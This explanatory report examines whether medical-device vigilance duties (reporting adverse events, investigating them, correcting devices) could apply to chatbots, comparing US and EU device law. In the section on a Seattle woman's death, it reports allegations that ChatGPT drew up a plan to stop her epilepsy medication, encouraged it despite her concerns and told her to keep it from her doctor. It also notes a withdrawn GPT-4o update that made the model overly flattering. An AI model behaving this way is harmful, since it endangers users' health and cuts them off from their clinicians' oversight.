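# Applying medical-device vigilance to general-purpose chatbots: adverse-event reporting, investigation and corrective action

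## What is device vigilance, and why propose it for chatbots?

Device vigilance is the set of legal duties that a medical device's maker has once the device is on sale. When a device may have hurt someone, the maker must report the event to a regulator, investigate it and correct the device if it was at fault. Since 2023, several academics and US advisory bodies have proposed some version of these duties for AI, a few of them with general-purpose chatbots in mind. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational product that its maker doesn't limit to a single use. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text.

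A death linked to a medical device and a death linked to a chatbot currently have very different legal consequences. In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued an early alert about Baxter's Novum IQ large volume pump, an infusion pump that feeds fluid or medicine into a patient at a set rate. The pump could deliver too little when it moved to a higher flow rate. By 27 June Baxter had reported 79 serious injuries and two deaths associated with the problem, according to *FDA alerts of Baxter infusion pump issue* (2025), a notice from AONL, a US association of nurse leaders.

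Reports like these are compulsory. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a hospital that suspects a device contributed to a patient's death must tell both the agency and the manufacturer. The manufacturer must file its own report once it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadlines are set in days, and neither a lawsuit nor proof that the device caused the harm is required. The manufacturer must also keep a file of complaints and evaluate each one. A recall can correct devices without removing them from use, as Baxter did with the same pump model in a recall of the most serious type, described in FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*.

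Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took an epilepsy drug that reduced her seizures but sometimes affected her speech. In January 2026, laid off and worried about job interviews, she began asking ChatGPT about lowering her dose. She died around 12 February, and the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, in October. *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026) summarises their complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping the drug entirely, encouraged her to keep to it despite her concerns, and told her before an appointment not to mention the plan to her doctor. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed her chat logs and found that she had raised concerns about the tapering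 at least 158 times, and that ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors but mostly did not. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

Wan's death led to a lawsuit, which her parents had to start themselves, more than eight months after she died. It joined a group of product-liability cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court is handling together. *Managing vulnerability*, a paper on young adults with chronic conditions, points out that companies market such chatbots as consumer tools, which regulators do not treat as medical devices. The FDA's reporting rules therefore did not apply. Some newer AI laws, including the EU's AI Act, have their own reporting duties with different triggers. Whether the tapering caused Wan's death is for the court to decide, but a pump maker would have had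 to report a comparable death without waiting for a ruling on the cause.

### Before sale and after it

A regulator can require evidence that a product is safe before it is sold, and can also require the seller to monitor it once people are using it. US regulators gained these powers over drugs at different times. Congress began to require evidence of safety before marketing in 1938, after more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. It did not require drug companies to report adverse reactions after marketing until 1962 (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, 2025).

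Device law now also covers the periods both before and after a product's release. Post-market surveillance is all systematic collection of safety information after release. The UK government's *Chapter 8*, part of a consultation on device rules, states the basic obligation that a manufacturer must continually monitor how a device performs once it is on the market. Vigilance is the part of post-market surveillance that a particular event triggers.

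Testing before sale misses some problems, which is why products are also monitored afterwards. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, observe that unexpected side effects and unapproved uses of a medicine are nearly impossible to anticipate, especially among people the trials hardly covered. Their example is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal the problem, and a warning and adjusted dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17 followed.

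No medical regulator approves general-purpose chatbots before release. Some academics think one should, at least when chatbots are used for medical work. Stephen Gilbert of Dresden University of Technology and his co-authors argued for this in *Nature Medicine* in June 2023, and Medical Xpress' *Researchers outline how AI chatbots could be approved as medical devices* (2023) quotes him as wanting safety and clinical efficacy "demonstrated and approved by regulators". A country could adopt vigilance without requiring approval before release. This is part of its appeal for Gailmard and colleagues, who want policymakers to be able to learn about AI risks without first overhauling existing institutions.

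In device vigilance, an adverse event is a harm, or a failure that could have caused harm, associated with a product, whether or not anyone has shown that the product caused it. A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but did not. US device law covers some near misses, because manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The British regulator, the MHRA, has a broader definition for software. Its guidance, quoted in the doctors' magazine Pulse Today, counts any event that "caused (or almost caused) an injury" or that affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) similarly defines AI "incidents" as events that caused or could have caused harm.

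Most adverse-event reporting is passive surveillance, in which a regulator waits for people or companies to send reports. Active surveillance means looking for harms that nobody has reported, for instance by searching health records. The difference matters most when no reports arrive. Pulse Today reports that the MHRA searched its database for incidents with AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's notes from a consultation, and found none. The scribes may have hurt nobody, or doctors may not have thought to report anything, and passive surveillance cannot show which. *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on high-risk devices, treats doctors' reports to MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device events, as a possible stopgap while active systems are being developed.

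(Usage is not quite settled. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes adverse event reporting as "proactive" monitoring, while Gailmard and colleagues describe it as passive. For a system that depends on somebody noticing a harm and filling in a form, "passive" seems the better word.)

The developer trains the model and corresponds to the device manufacturer. A deployer offers or uses a product that runs on someone else's model, as a clinic does when it puts a chatbot on its website. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, so Wan's case had no separate deployer. The case also had no equivalent of the hospital in the pump example, which had trained staff at the bedside and a legal duty to report a death.

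### The case for the analogy

The US government's National AI Advisory Committee recommended adverse event reporting for AI in November 2023 (NAIAC, 2025), and academic proposals appeared the same year. By mid-2025, the California report, which experts wrote at the governor's request, and a Stanford University policy brief had taken up the idea. Most of this work is about advanced AI in general. Gailmard and colleagues, for example, would start with severe events such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. This list combines harm to people like Wan with quite different incidents involving hackers or autonomous agents. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* focuses more on ordinary users. It names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, says they should count as high-risk "just like medical device", and calls for a public register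 where consumers, relatives and health professionals could report harm.

The most common argument in this literature is that some harms show up only in use. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) holds that the most serious risks of advanced systems often emerge only after release, and that testing cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave with real users. Wan's use of ChatGPT, for example, would be hard to reproduce in a pre-release test. She and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270,000 messages over about three years. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 a week, sometimes in conversations that ran for hours into the night, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 figure that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took any account of how people interact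 with the system, though developers' tests have probably improved since then.

OpenAI has had a failure of this kind. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that Wan mostly used, after finding that the update had made the chatbot too agreeable and flattering. This is roughly what a device maker does in a correction, but OpenAI decided for itself whether the problem was bad enough to act on and how much to tell the public.

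Another argument for vigilance is that private companies hold most of the information about how these systems perform after release, and Stanford HAI notes that neither policymakers nor the public can get it. If anything, the imbalance is greater than with devices. A pump maker often learns of a failure because a hospital reports it, while a chatbot developer may already have the whole conversation on its servers. The developer may still not know that anyone was harmed, and privacy limits how freely it can look. Gailmard and colleagues add that reports could also show that some feared harms are rarer than expected, which companies might welcome. Without such data, regulators have trouble separating speculation from harms that have actually happened.

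Chatbots are also used so widely that even rare harms could add up. Millions of patients regularly ask them for medical advice, according to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). In that physician-led study, four chatbots each answered 222 questions of the kind patients ask in primary care, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama. Those models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, and a patient may ignore an unsafe answer and come to no harm. But even if only one answer in 100,000 led to serious harm, ten million health questions would produce a hundred such cases among people who don't know one another. A family doctor would be unlikely to see two of them, but someone collecting reports centrally might see the pattern.

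### Where the analogy strains

A pump that delivers less than its setting has failed, and an engineer can measure the shortfall. ChatGPT has no setting to compare with. Wan consulted it about relationships, health insurance and medication, and she was not unusual in this. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, notes that the boundaries between uses are blurry and that one person's use may shift over time. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that people also use other products in ways their makers never planned, but point out that developers often design generative AI to be open-ended, which makes it hard to define what to measure. A reporting system needs at least a rough definition to distinguish a failure from a conversation that went badly.

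The lack of a single purpose also creates a legal problem. Device law depends largely on intended purpose, the use for which a maker markets its product, and *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* argues that most health regulation struggles with ChatGPT for this reason. According to *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, a product's claims and functions also count, so OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT is not a medical device does not settle the question.

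The product also keeps changing. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, and a family friend found Wan's body the next day. When a pump is faulty, an investigator can usually test another of the same model. In Wan's case, the public had lost access to the model before anyone knew of the death, and OpenAI's public response relied on that fact. Keeping a copy of the old model would only partly help, because the same input can produce different outputs, and Weidinger and colleagues stress how difficult it is to trace an output back to a choice about training data or design. Deployers who adapt a model can also introduce faults. However, a developer that runs its own chatbot can change it for every user at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025, while a pump maker has to write to its customers and rely on them to act.

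Probably the deepest difference is in how the product leads to injury. When a pump delivers too little medicine, the patient is underdosed regardless of what they think. ChatGPT produced text, and Wan decided what to do with it. She had her own reasons for wanting a lower dose, and she had doctors, to whom the chatbot sometimes referred her back. Her family's lawyer argues, in effect, that the product shaped her decision. He told reporters that the model used what she had told it to present itself as a warm and knowledgeable guide. *Technological folie à deux* describes a related mechanism, in which chatbot and user reinforce each other's beliefs over a long exchange, though the paper calls this a theoretical risk. If it is right, there may be no single message that anyone could identify as the malfunction.

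Still, a user's decision does not by itself exclude an event from vigilance. Gailmard and colleagues list user difficulties, such as those caused by poor instructions or labels, among the risks that the FDA's reporting systems already capture. In those cases too, the harm reaches the patient because someone read something and acted on it. The difficulty is in working out afterwards how much of the harm the product caused.

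## What must a device maker do when a device may have hurt someone?

An invented case illustrates the duties to report, investigate and correct. On Monday 1 June, a patient in an Ohio hospital is receiving morphine through an infusion pump after an operation. A nurse lowers the rate, but the patient keeps receiving far more than the new setting. Her breathing becomes dangerously slow, the staff give her an antidote, and she recovers. The pump may have failed, or the nurse may have pressed the wrong key.

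### From the ward to the regulator

The American reporting duties are in Part 803 of the federal food and drug regulations, the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021). (The FDA has since made what it calls "non-substantive" changes to the wording to match its new quality rules.) An injury is serious under Part 803 if it threatens the patient's life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. The Ohio patient's injury qualifies because it was life-threatening.

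The hospital has 10 work days after its medical staff learn of the event to report it to the pump's manufacturer, so its deadline is 15 June. If the patient had died, the hospital would also have had to report to the FDA. Nursing homes, outpatient clinics and home-care providers have the same duties. Doctors' own practices, patients and patients' relatives don't have to report, but they may send the FDA a voluntary report.

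The manufacturer's reporting period can begin before the hospital's report arrives. On Wednesday 3 June, a nurse describes the event to a technician from the pump company who has come to service other equipment. Even if the technician forgets to pass this on, the company has legally "become aware" of the event, because one of its employees has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The company has 30 calendar days, until 3 July, to report to the FDA. The current FDA rule, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, covers information "from any source", so a newspaper article or a lawyer's letter could also start the 30 days.

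"Reasonably suggests" is a low bar. Any information can meet it, including an observation or a professional opinion, and the device need only be a possible factor in the injury. Part 803 expressly includes events caused by user error, poor design or inadequate labelling. So the company has to report even if it is convinced that the Ohio nurse pressed the wrong key.

The company can decide not to report an injury if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the pump did not contribute to it. A log showing that staff had disconnected the pump hours earlier might be enough. The company must keep the information behind its decision on file. Because it is judging its own product, much depends on its honesty.

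On 9 June a hospital engineer in Oregon tests a pump of the same model with no patient attached and finds that it runs too fast. The hospital doesn't have to report this, since nobody was hurt, but the engineer calls the manufacturer. The manufacturer must file a malfunction report within 30 calendar days, because the fault would be likely to kill or seriously injure a patient if it recurred. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's performance specifications, which include every claim on the label, or to otherwise perform as intended. This definition is easy to apply to a pump, because the engineer can compare the volume delivered with the number on the screen.

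By Thursday 11 June the company's quality manager has connected the two events with some older complaints and decided that the pumps need fixing at once. Under FDA's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*, the company now has a shorter deadline of five work days, until 18 June, to report an event that calls for remedial action "to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". The five days start when someone who manages technical, scientific or regulatory staff, or whose job includes collecting and reporting adverse events, learns that action is needed, so the technician's knowledge would not have started them. The FDA can also ask in writing for five-day reports on a type of event, and the company must then send one for every similar event during the period the agency has set.

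The company must report everything "reasonably known" to it, which includes anything it could find out by contacting the hospital or testing the pump, not just what the technician heard. If information is still missing, the company must explain why and describe how it tried to get it. If the information turns up later, the company must file a supplemental report.

Under Part 803, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused or contributed to the event, and the company may deny that they did. The company therefore has less reason to wait for certainty before reporting, although a patient's lawyer can still read the public version of the report.

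### Finding the cause

The FDA holds the manufacturer responsible for investigating each event and evaluating its cause, as well as reporting it. The agency does not accept even a timely report as compliant unless the manufacturer has also evaluated the event under the quality-system rules in Part 820.

FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) rewrote Part 820 around ISO 13485, an international standard for how device companies manage quality, and the new version took effect on 2 February 2026. The FDA kept some American requirements on top of the standard. According to NSF's *FDA QMSR what changed and why it matters*, a guide from a testing and certification body, these include records of complaint evaluation and the documents that support device reports. Makers of some low-risk devices are exempt from most of Part 820, but according to FDA's *Quality Management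 System Regulation (QMSR)*, they must still keep complaint files.

In the pump case, the complaint file would record the device, the date, the complainant, what happened, and what the company did about it. ISO 13485 requires the company to decide whether to investigate each complaint and to write down its reasons if it does not. Suppose the company's engineers download the Ohio pump's log, repeat the nurse's steps on a test bench, and find a software fault. If someone lowers the rate while an alarm is sounding, the screen shows the new rate but the motor keeps running at the old one.

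The company would have to do more than repair the Ohio pump. Under the standard, corrective action means removing the cause of a failure so that it does not happen again, and preventive action means removing the cause of a failure that has not yet happened. Here the corrective action is to rewrite the faulty code and change the testing that missed it. If another of the company's pumps contains the same code but has never failed, fixing that one is preventive. The company must check that its change does not make the device less safe in some other way, and later review whether the change worked.

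The company also keeps a file on each event that is or may be reportable, including its internal deliberations about whether to report it. It must keep the file for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and an authorised FDA employee may examine and copy it at any reasonable time. Inspectors can therefore also check the events that the company chose not to report.

### Fixing the pumps already in use

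On 22 June the company starts sending hospitals a software update, along with a warning not to change the rate during an alarm until they have installed it. This is a recall, even though every pump stays at the bedside. Part 806 of the regulations distinguishes a correction, such as repairing a device or changing its label where it is, from a removal, in which the company takes the device away. The company must report either one to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health, unless it has already reported the action under Part 803. It must keep records of all corrections and removals, and a written justification for not reporting those that do not meet the threshold.

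The FDA assigns the recall to one of three classes. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, and the invented pump would probably belong there. The company writes to its customers, checks that they received the notice and acted on it, and sends the agency progress reports. The FDA closes the recall once the company has made all reasonable efforts to correct the pumps and it is reasonable to assume that they have been corrected. Some pumps may never get the update, because a hospital has resold them or left them in a cupboard.

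Most recalls are voluntary, meaning that the company starts them. If this company refused, the FDA could act under Part 810. It would first give the company a chance to consult with it. If it then found a reasonable probability that the pump would cause serious adverse health consequences or death, it could order the company to stop distributing the pump immediately and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. The company could ask for a hearing, and the FDA could extend the order to a recall only after that stage. A mandatory recall cannot take devices from individual patients, who receive a warning instead. It also cannot take devices out of hospitals if the FDA decides that removing them would be riskier than leaving them in use, as might happen if a hospital had no other pumps.

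The FDA can also require a company to look for problems. Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order a surveillance study of certain medium- and high-risk devices, for example if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The company has 30 days to submit a plan and must start the study within 15 months of the order. For the pump, the FDA might want to know how often patients at home receive the wrong dose, since patients and relatives who run a pump have no duty to report. Such active surveillance can produce a rate of harm, whereas individual reports give only a count. But the FDA has to order it device by device, and results take years.

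### The same pump in Europe

Suppose the company also sells the pump in Germany. Its duties there begin before anything goes wrong. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires a post-market surveillance system for each device. The system must be based on a written plan and gather data "actively and systematically" throughout the device's life. The company must use the data to update its assessment of benefits and risks, its instructions and, where necessary, the pump's design.

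The company must also write a periodic safety update report. Infusion pumps that could be hazardous if they delivered the wrong dose are in class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes, so the company must update the report at least once a year. The report gives the company's conclusions about benefit and risk, the sales volume, an estimate of how many and what kind of people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. The number of users or uses is the denominator needed to turn a count of harms into a rate. The company must make the report available to its notified body, the independent organisation that certifies the device, and to national regulators if they ask for it.

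EU law requires companies to report serious incidents. For devices, these are malfunctions and certain other problems, including poor instructions, that led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. Both the Ohio injury and the Oregon bench test would count if they had happened in Munich. The company must report as soon as it has established that a causal link with the device is reasonably possible, and no later than a deadline counted from the day it becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is two days for a serious public health threat, such as a fault putting patients in many hospitals in immediate danger. It is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, such as the patient's slowed breathing, and 15 days for other serious incidents, which would include the bench test.

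A company that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, by the same deadline. The American rule also favours reporting but is less explicit about doubtful cases. If a patient or doctor reports a suspected serious incident directly to a national regulator, the regulator must make sure the manufacturer knows. A manufacturer that does not consider the incident serious must explain why, and the regulator can overrule it.

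### Counting the smaller failures

The EU also requires trend reporting, for which Part 803 has no direct equivalent. A company must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not individually serious, or of expected side effects. This applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and has created, or may create, unacceptable risks. The company specifies the expected frequency, observation period and statistical method in advance.

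Suppose the pump sometimes gives a false alarm and pauses the infusion for a few seconds. The company's documents predict 20 such pauses a month across all the pumps in use, and one month there are 35. If the pauses occur independently and the true rate has not changed, the count should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The chance of 35 or more is then

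$$P(X \geq 35) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{34} \frac{e^{-20}\,20^k}{k!} \approx 0.0015,$$

or about one month in 670. The increase is probably real, though the company would still have to consider whether it matters for patients. If hospitals had meanwhile doubled the number of pumps in use, the expected count would be 40, and 35 would be no cause for concern. The method depends on a sensible baseline as well as an accurate denominator. A company that predicted 50 pauses a month would have nothing to report in either case.

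### Who controls the European investigation

In the EU, as in the United States, the manufacturer investigates a serious incident, but EU law gives national regulators an explicit role. The regulator must monitor the manufacturer's investigation and may intervene or start an independent one. The company must tell the regulator before altering the device in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. In the pump case, the engineers would have to tell the German authorities before installing the new software on the Munich pump to see whether it fixed the fault. At the end, the company submits a final report with its conclusions and any corrective action.

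The EU calls a fix to devices already in use a "field safety corrective action". The company must report the action before carrying it out, unless it is too urgent to wait. The American correction of 22 June would be reportable in the EU because the pumps sold there run the same software.

The company must tell users about the action in a field safety notice and, except in urgent cases, show the regulator a draft first. The notice must identify the affected devices, explain the malfunction and the risk "without understating the level of risk", and tell users what to do. If a national regulator finds that a device presents an unacceptable risk, it must require the company to correct the device and, in proportion to the risk, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not do enough in time, the regulator must take measures itself. Other EU countries must then take similar measures,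 unless one of them or the European Commission objects within two months.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | A serious incident, including one that might have caused serious harm, where a link with the device is at least reasonably possible; also significant trends in lesser incidents |
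| **Deadline for the manufacturer** | 30 calendar days; 5 work days if urgent remedial action is needed or the FDA has asked | 15 days; 10 for death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| **Who reports** | Manufacturers and importers; hospitals and similar facilities for deaths and serious injuries | Manufacturers; governments must encourage health professionals, users and patients to report |
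| **Who investigates** | The manufacturer, subject to FDA inspection | The manufacturer, monitored by a national regulator that can open its own investigation |
| **Who can order a correction** | The FDA, which can order a halt to distribution and use and, after the chance of a hearing, a recall | National regulators; the Commission can also impose EU-wide measures |
| **What the public sees** | Event reports in MAUDE, without trade secrets or personal details; recall notices | Field safety notices; some access to the central database is planned |

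The American public can therefore see individual reports of suspected harm, while Europeans mostly see warnings issued after a decision to act. An EU regulator may know as much about a pump as the FDA does, but outsiders are less likely to spot a pattern before the company or the regulator does.

### What is changing in Europe

EUDAMED, the EU's central device database, is still unfinished. It should eventually receive all of these reports and pass them automatically to the right national regulators. Four of its modules, covering companies, devices, certificates and regulators' market surveillance, became mandatory on 28 May 2026, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), a notice from the Austrian regulator BASG.

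The vigilance module is not among them. The European Commission lists it as under development, and companies will have to use it starting six months after an official notice that it works. DNV's *EUDAMED mandatory use*, a certification company's guide, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the expected release date, and Medical Device Network's *Medtech manufacturers urged not to delay addressing EUDAMED mandates* reports that the module should be compulsory by 2027. Nine years after the EU adopted the Regulation, companies still report through national channels.

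The deadlines may change too, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision to reduce the burden on manufacturers. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that companies would get 30 days instead of 15 to report the less grave serious incidents. The maker of a class IIb pump would update its safety report after the first year and then every two years, or sooner after a significant change. Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, notes that the 30-day deadline would not apply to deaths, serious deterioration in health or public health threats. The report on the Munich patient's injury would still be due within 10 days, while the one on the bench test would be due within 30, as in the United States.

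The European Parliament's health committee has backed a version that keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, objects that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December. The member states must also agree to the revision, and the 15-day limit applies until it becomes law.

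## How well has device vigilance worked?

The FDA receives between two and four million device reports a year, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Some of these reports have led to warnings and recalls. Many others arrive late or without basic details, and some events are never reported. Researchers know far more about the American system than the European one because MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, is public.

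### Late reports

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) measured how often companies meet the 30-day deadline. They compared the date each company said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received its report. The sample contained 4,432,548 manufacturer reports on 88,448 devices, received between September 2019 and December 2022.

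| Time from the company's learning of the event to the FDA's receiving the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

*Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group's press release on the study, begins with a figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline. That total is larger than the table might suggest because it adds the 685,094 undatable reports, some of which were presumably on time, to the 600,497 that were late by the companies' own dates. Without the undatable reports, about 16% of reports were late. The real share could be higher, since even that figure depends on companies being truthful about when they learned of an event.

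Companies filed about 7% of death reports late (1,004 reports), compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on class III devices, the FDA's highest risk class, were late, compared with 6.9% for class I, the lowest.

Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Thirteen devices, including Becton Dickinson's infusion pumps, Abbott's glucose monitors and Medtronic's insulin pumps, accounted for 50.4%, according to Medical Device Network. Most of the 3,028 manufacturers contributed little to the total, so the deadline is probably realistic.

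A Becton Dickinson (BD) spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the company's late reports came from a review of old service records, not from customer complaints it had held back. BD had searched two million records dating from 2018 after an FDA inspection in March 2020, and reported the events it found. If so, BD had information about possible harms for up to two years without recognising it. That is still a failure, but a different one from hiding complaints. A company that searches its old records honestly will file many late reports at once, so a regulator that punished every late report equally might discourage companies from looking.

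Everhart and his co-authors could not tell why companies reported late or whether the delays hurt anyone. They want the FDA to send more warning letters, and perhaps to publish a list of manufacturers or devices with many late reports. They also suggest that the agency's electronic form should reject any report without the date the company learned of the event. This change looks easy to make, and it would have removed most of the uncertainty in their study.

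### Reports that the regulator or the public did not see

The best-known case of withheld reports involves Philips Respironics. In 2021 the company recalled more than 15 million ventilators and sleep apnoea machines because their noise-dampening foam could break down and users could inhale the debris. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before it notified the FDA.

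By the FDA's count, Philips filed 30 reports about foam breakdown from 2011 to April 2021. After that, the agency received more than 116,000 by the end of 2023. According to GAO, over 500 of the reports since 2021 concerned deaths. These reports do not prove that the foam killed anyone, since people with sleep apnoea often have other serious illnesses and publicity prompts people to report. Philips has said that it assessed the earlier complaints case by case, but nobody outside the company can check how well it did so until an inspector reads the complaint file.

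Other reports stayed out of public view with the FDA's agreement. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, which began in the late 1990s, the agency let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems with certain devices instead of individual reports. This was sensible enough, because another report of a familiar fault takes a reviewer's time and adds little. But the FDA did not put the summaries in MAUDE, its public database of device reports.

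In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 through the FDA's summary reporting programme rather than in MAUDE, the public database. For surgical staplers in 2016, MAUDE contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions, while the summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who consulted MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have seen fewer than 1% of the reported events. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data.

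Manufacturers can still report some malfunctions in grouped summaries, but these summaries are now public, and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries individually. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for summary reporting. One report may therefore represent many events, so the number of reports may understate the number of events.

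### Events that nobody reports

Manufacturers can report only the adverse events they know about, and they often depend on doctors and nurses to tell them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay et al., 2026) combined 19 surveys of health workers about device reporting. On average, 94% agreed that reporting makes patients safer. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one, and 42% did not know that their country had a programme for monitoring such events.

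Eighteen of the surveys came from India, where the national programme began only in 2015, and the other came from Saudi Arabia. American hospitals have had a legal duty to report for much longer, so the percentages may not apply to them. The results also varied widely between surveys. The 17% is the share of staff who have ever reported, and it includes a nurse who has seen ten events and reported one, so the share of events that reach a regulator could be much lower.

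Fear of blame is only one reason staff may not report an adverse event. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a review of the subject, lists others: staff do not realise that a device was involved, do not know how to report, or work in places where reporting is uncommon. Failure to realise that a device was involved is the hardest of these to fix with training or penalties. If a pump slowly underdoses a patient who is already very ill, staff may notice only that the patient is getting worse.

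Under-reporting also makes it hard to interpret the reports that do arrive. The expected number of reports is roughly

$$R = N \times h \times p,$$

where $N$ is the number of times people use the device, $h$ is the chance that a use leads to a reportable event, and $p$ is the chance that someone reports the event. Suppose two pumps each generate 50 reports a year, and hospitals use the first 10,000 times and the second 100,000 times. If staff report the same share of events for both, the first pump is ten times as dangerous. If staff are ten times as likely to report problems with the first pump, perhaps because it has been in the news, the two are equally safe.

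MAUDE supplies only $R$. It does not record how many procedures doctors carry out, so *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices that treat irregular heartbeats, could describe the kinds of event people had reported for each catheter but could not determine which catheter was safer. The jump in Philips reports after April 2021 is an extreme example of a change in $p$, since the foam did not become thousands of times more dangerous that spring.

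### Recalls that the regulator does not control

GAO examined 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers started all of them voluntarily. In 96% of cases the company had identified the problem itself, and in another 145 cases it acted after the FDA found a violation. The FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none. It has ordered a device recall only four times since Congress gave it that power in 1990, most recently in 1992.

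The record could mean that the threat of an order is effective, since a company that expects one has good reason to act first. GAO's interviews with FDA officials support a less favorable explanation, that the power is hard to use. In a voluntary recall, the manufacturer writes the plan, and the FDA can recommend changes but cannot require them. To take control, the FDA would have to begin the order process described earlier, which officials consider slow and expensive.

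So the agency negotiates with companies. In one case the FDA wanted a company to alert the press and the company refused. The agency can issue its own warning, but hospitals may then receive two different accounts of the same danger. In other cases companies wanted to tell only doctors about a problem, while the FDA thought patients should be told too. One manufacturer proposed to fix a device by changing its instructions. Officials thought new wording was not enough, and the manufacturer agreed to remove the device only after emails and several conference calls.

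The FDA also has too few people to check that recalls work. Officials told GAO that they often skip reviews of companies' progress reports and in-person checks on whether customers received and followed the recall notice. They concentrate on the most serious recalls and on the early stages of each one. The agency had begun hiring three more recall staff and had arranged for a contractor, but it could not fill the posts after a federal hiring freeze in early 2025, and the contract was cancelled.

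Closing a recall is the lowest priority. The FDA aims to do this within three months after the manufacturer finishes its work. GAO found that the agency missed this target 74% of the time, even though GAO counted three months as 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months. For the most serious class of recall, the average wait was 263 business days, or about a year.

The FDA's final review is when someone other than the manufacturer confirms that the repair has happened. For most recalls that confirmation comes late, and GAO's findings about skipped checks suggest that it may sometimes rest largely on the company's own account. A late closure doesn't necessarily leave a patient with a faulty device, since by then the company says that it has corrected or collected everything it reasonably could. But the delay can also do harm if patients avoid a repaired device because its recall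 still appears to be open.

GAO recommended that the health department work out how many recall staff the FDA needs and consider asking Congress for power over voluntary recall plans. The department accepted the first recommendation and said it would consider the second. FDA officials warned that new powers might be of little use without the staff to exercise them. The same warning would apply to any agency given vigilance powers over AI developers.

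### Devices that use AI

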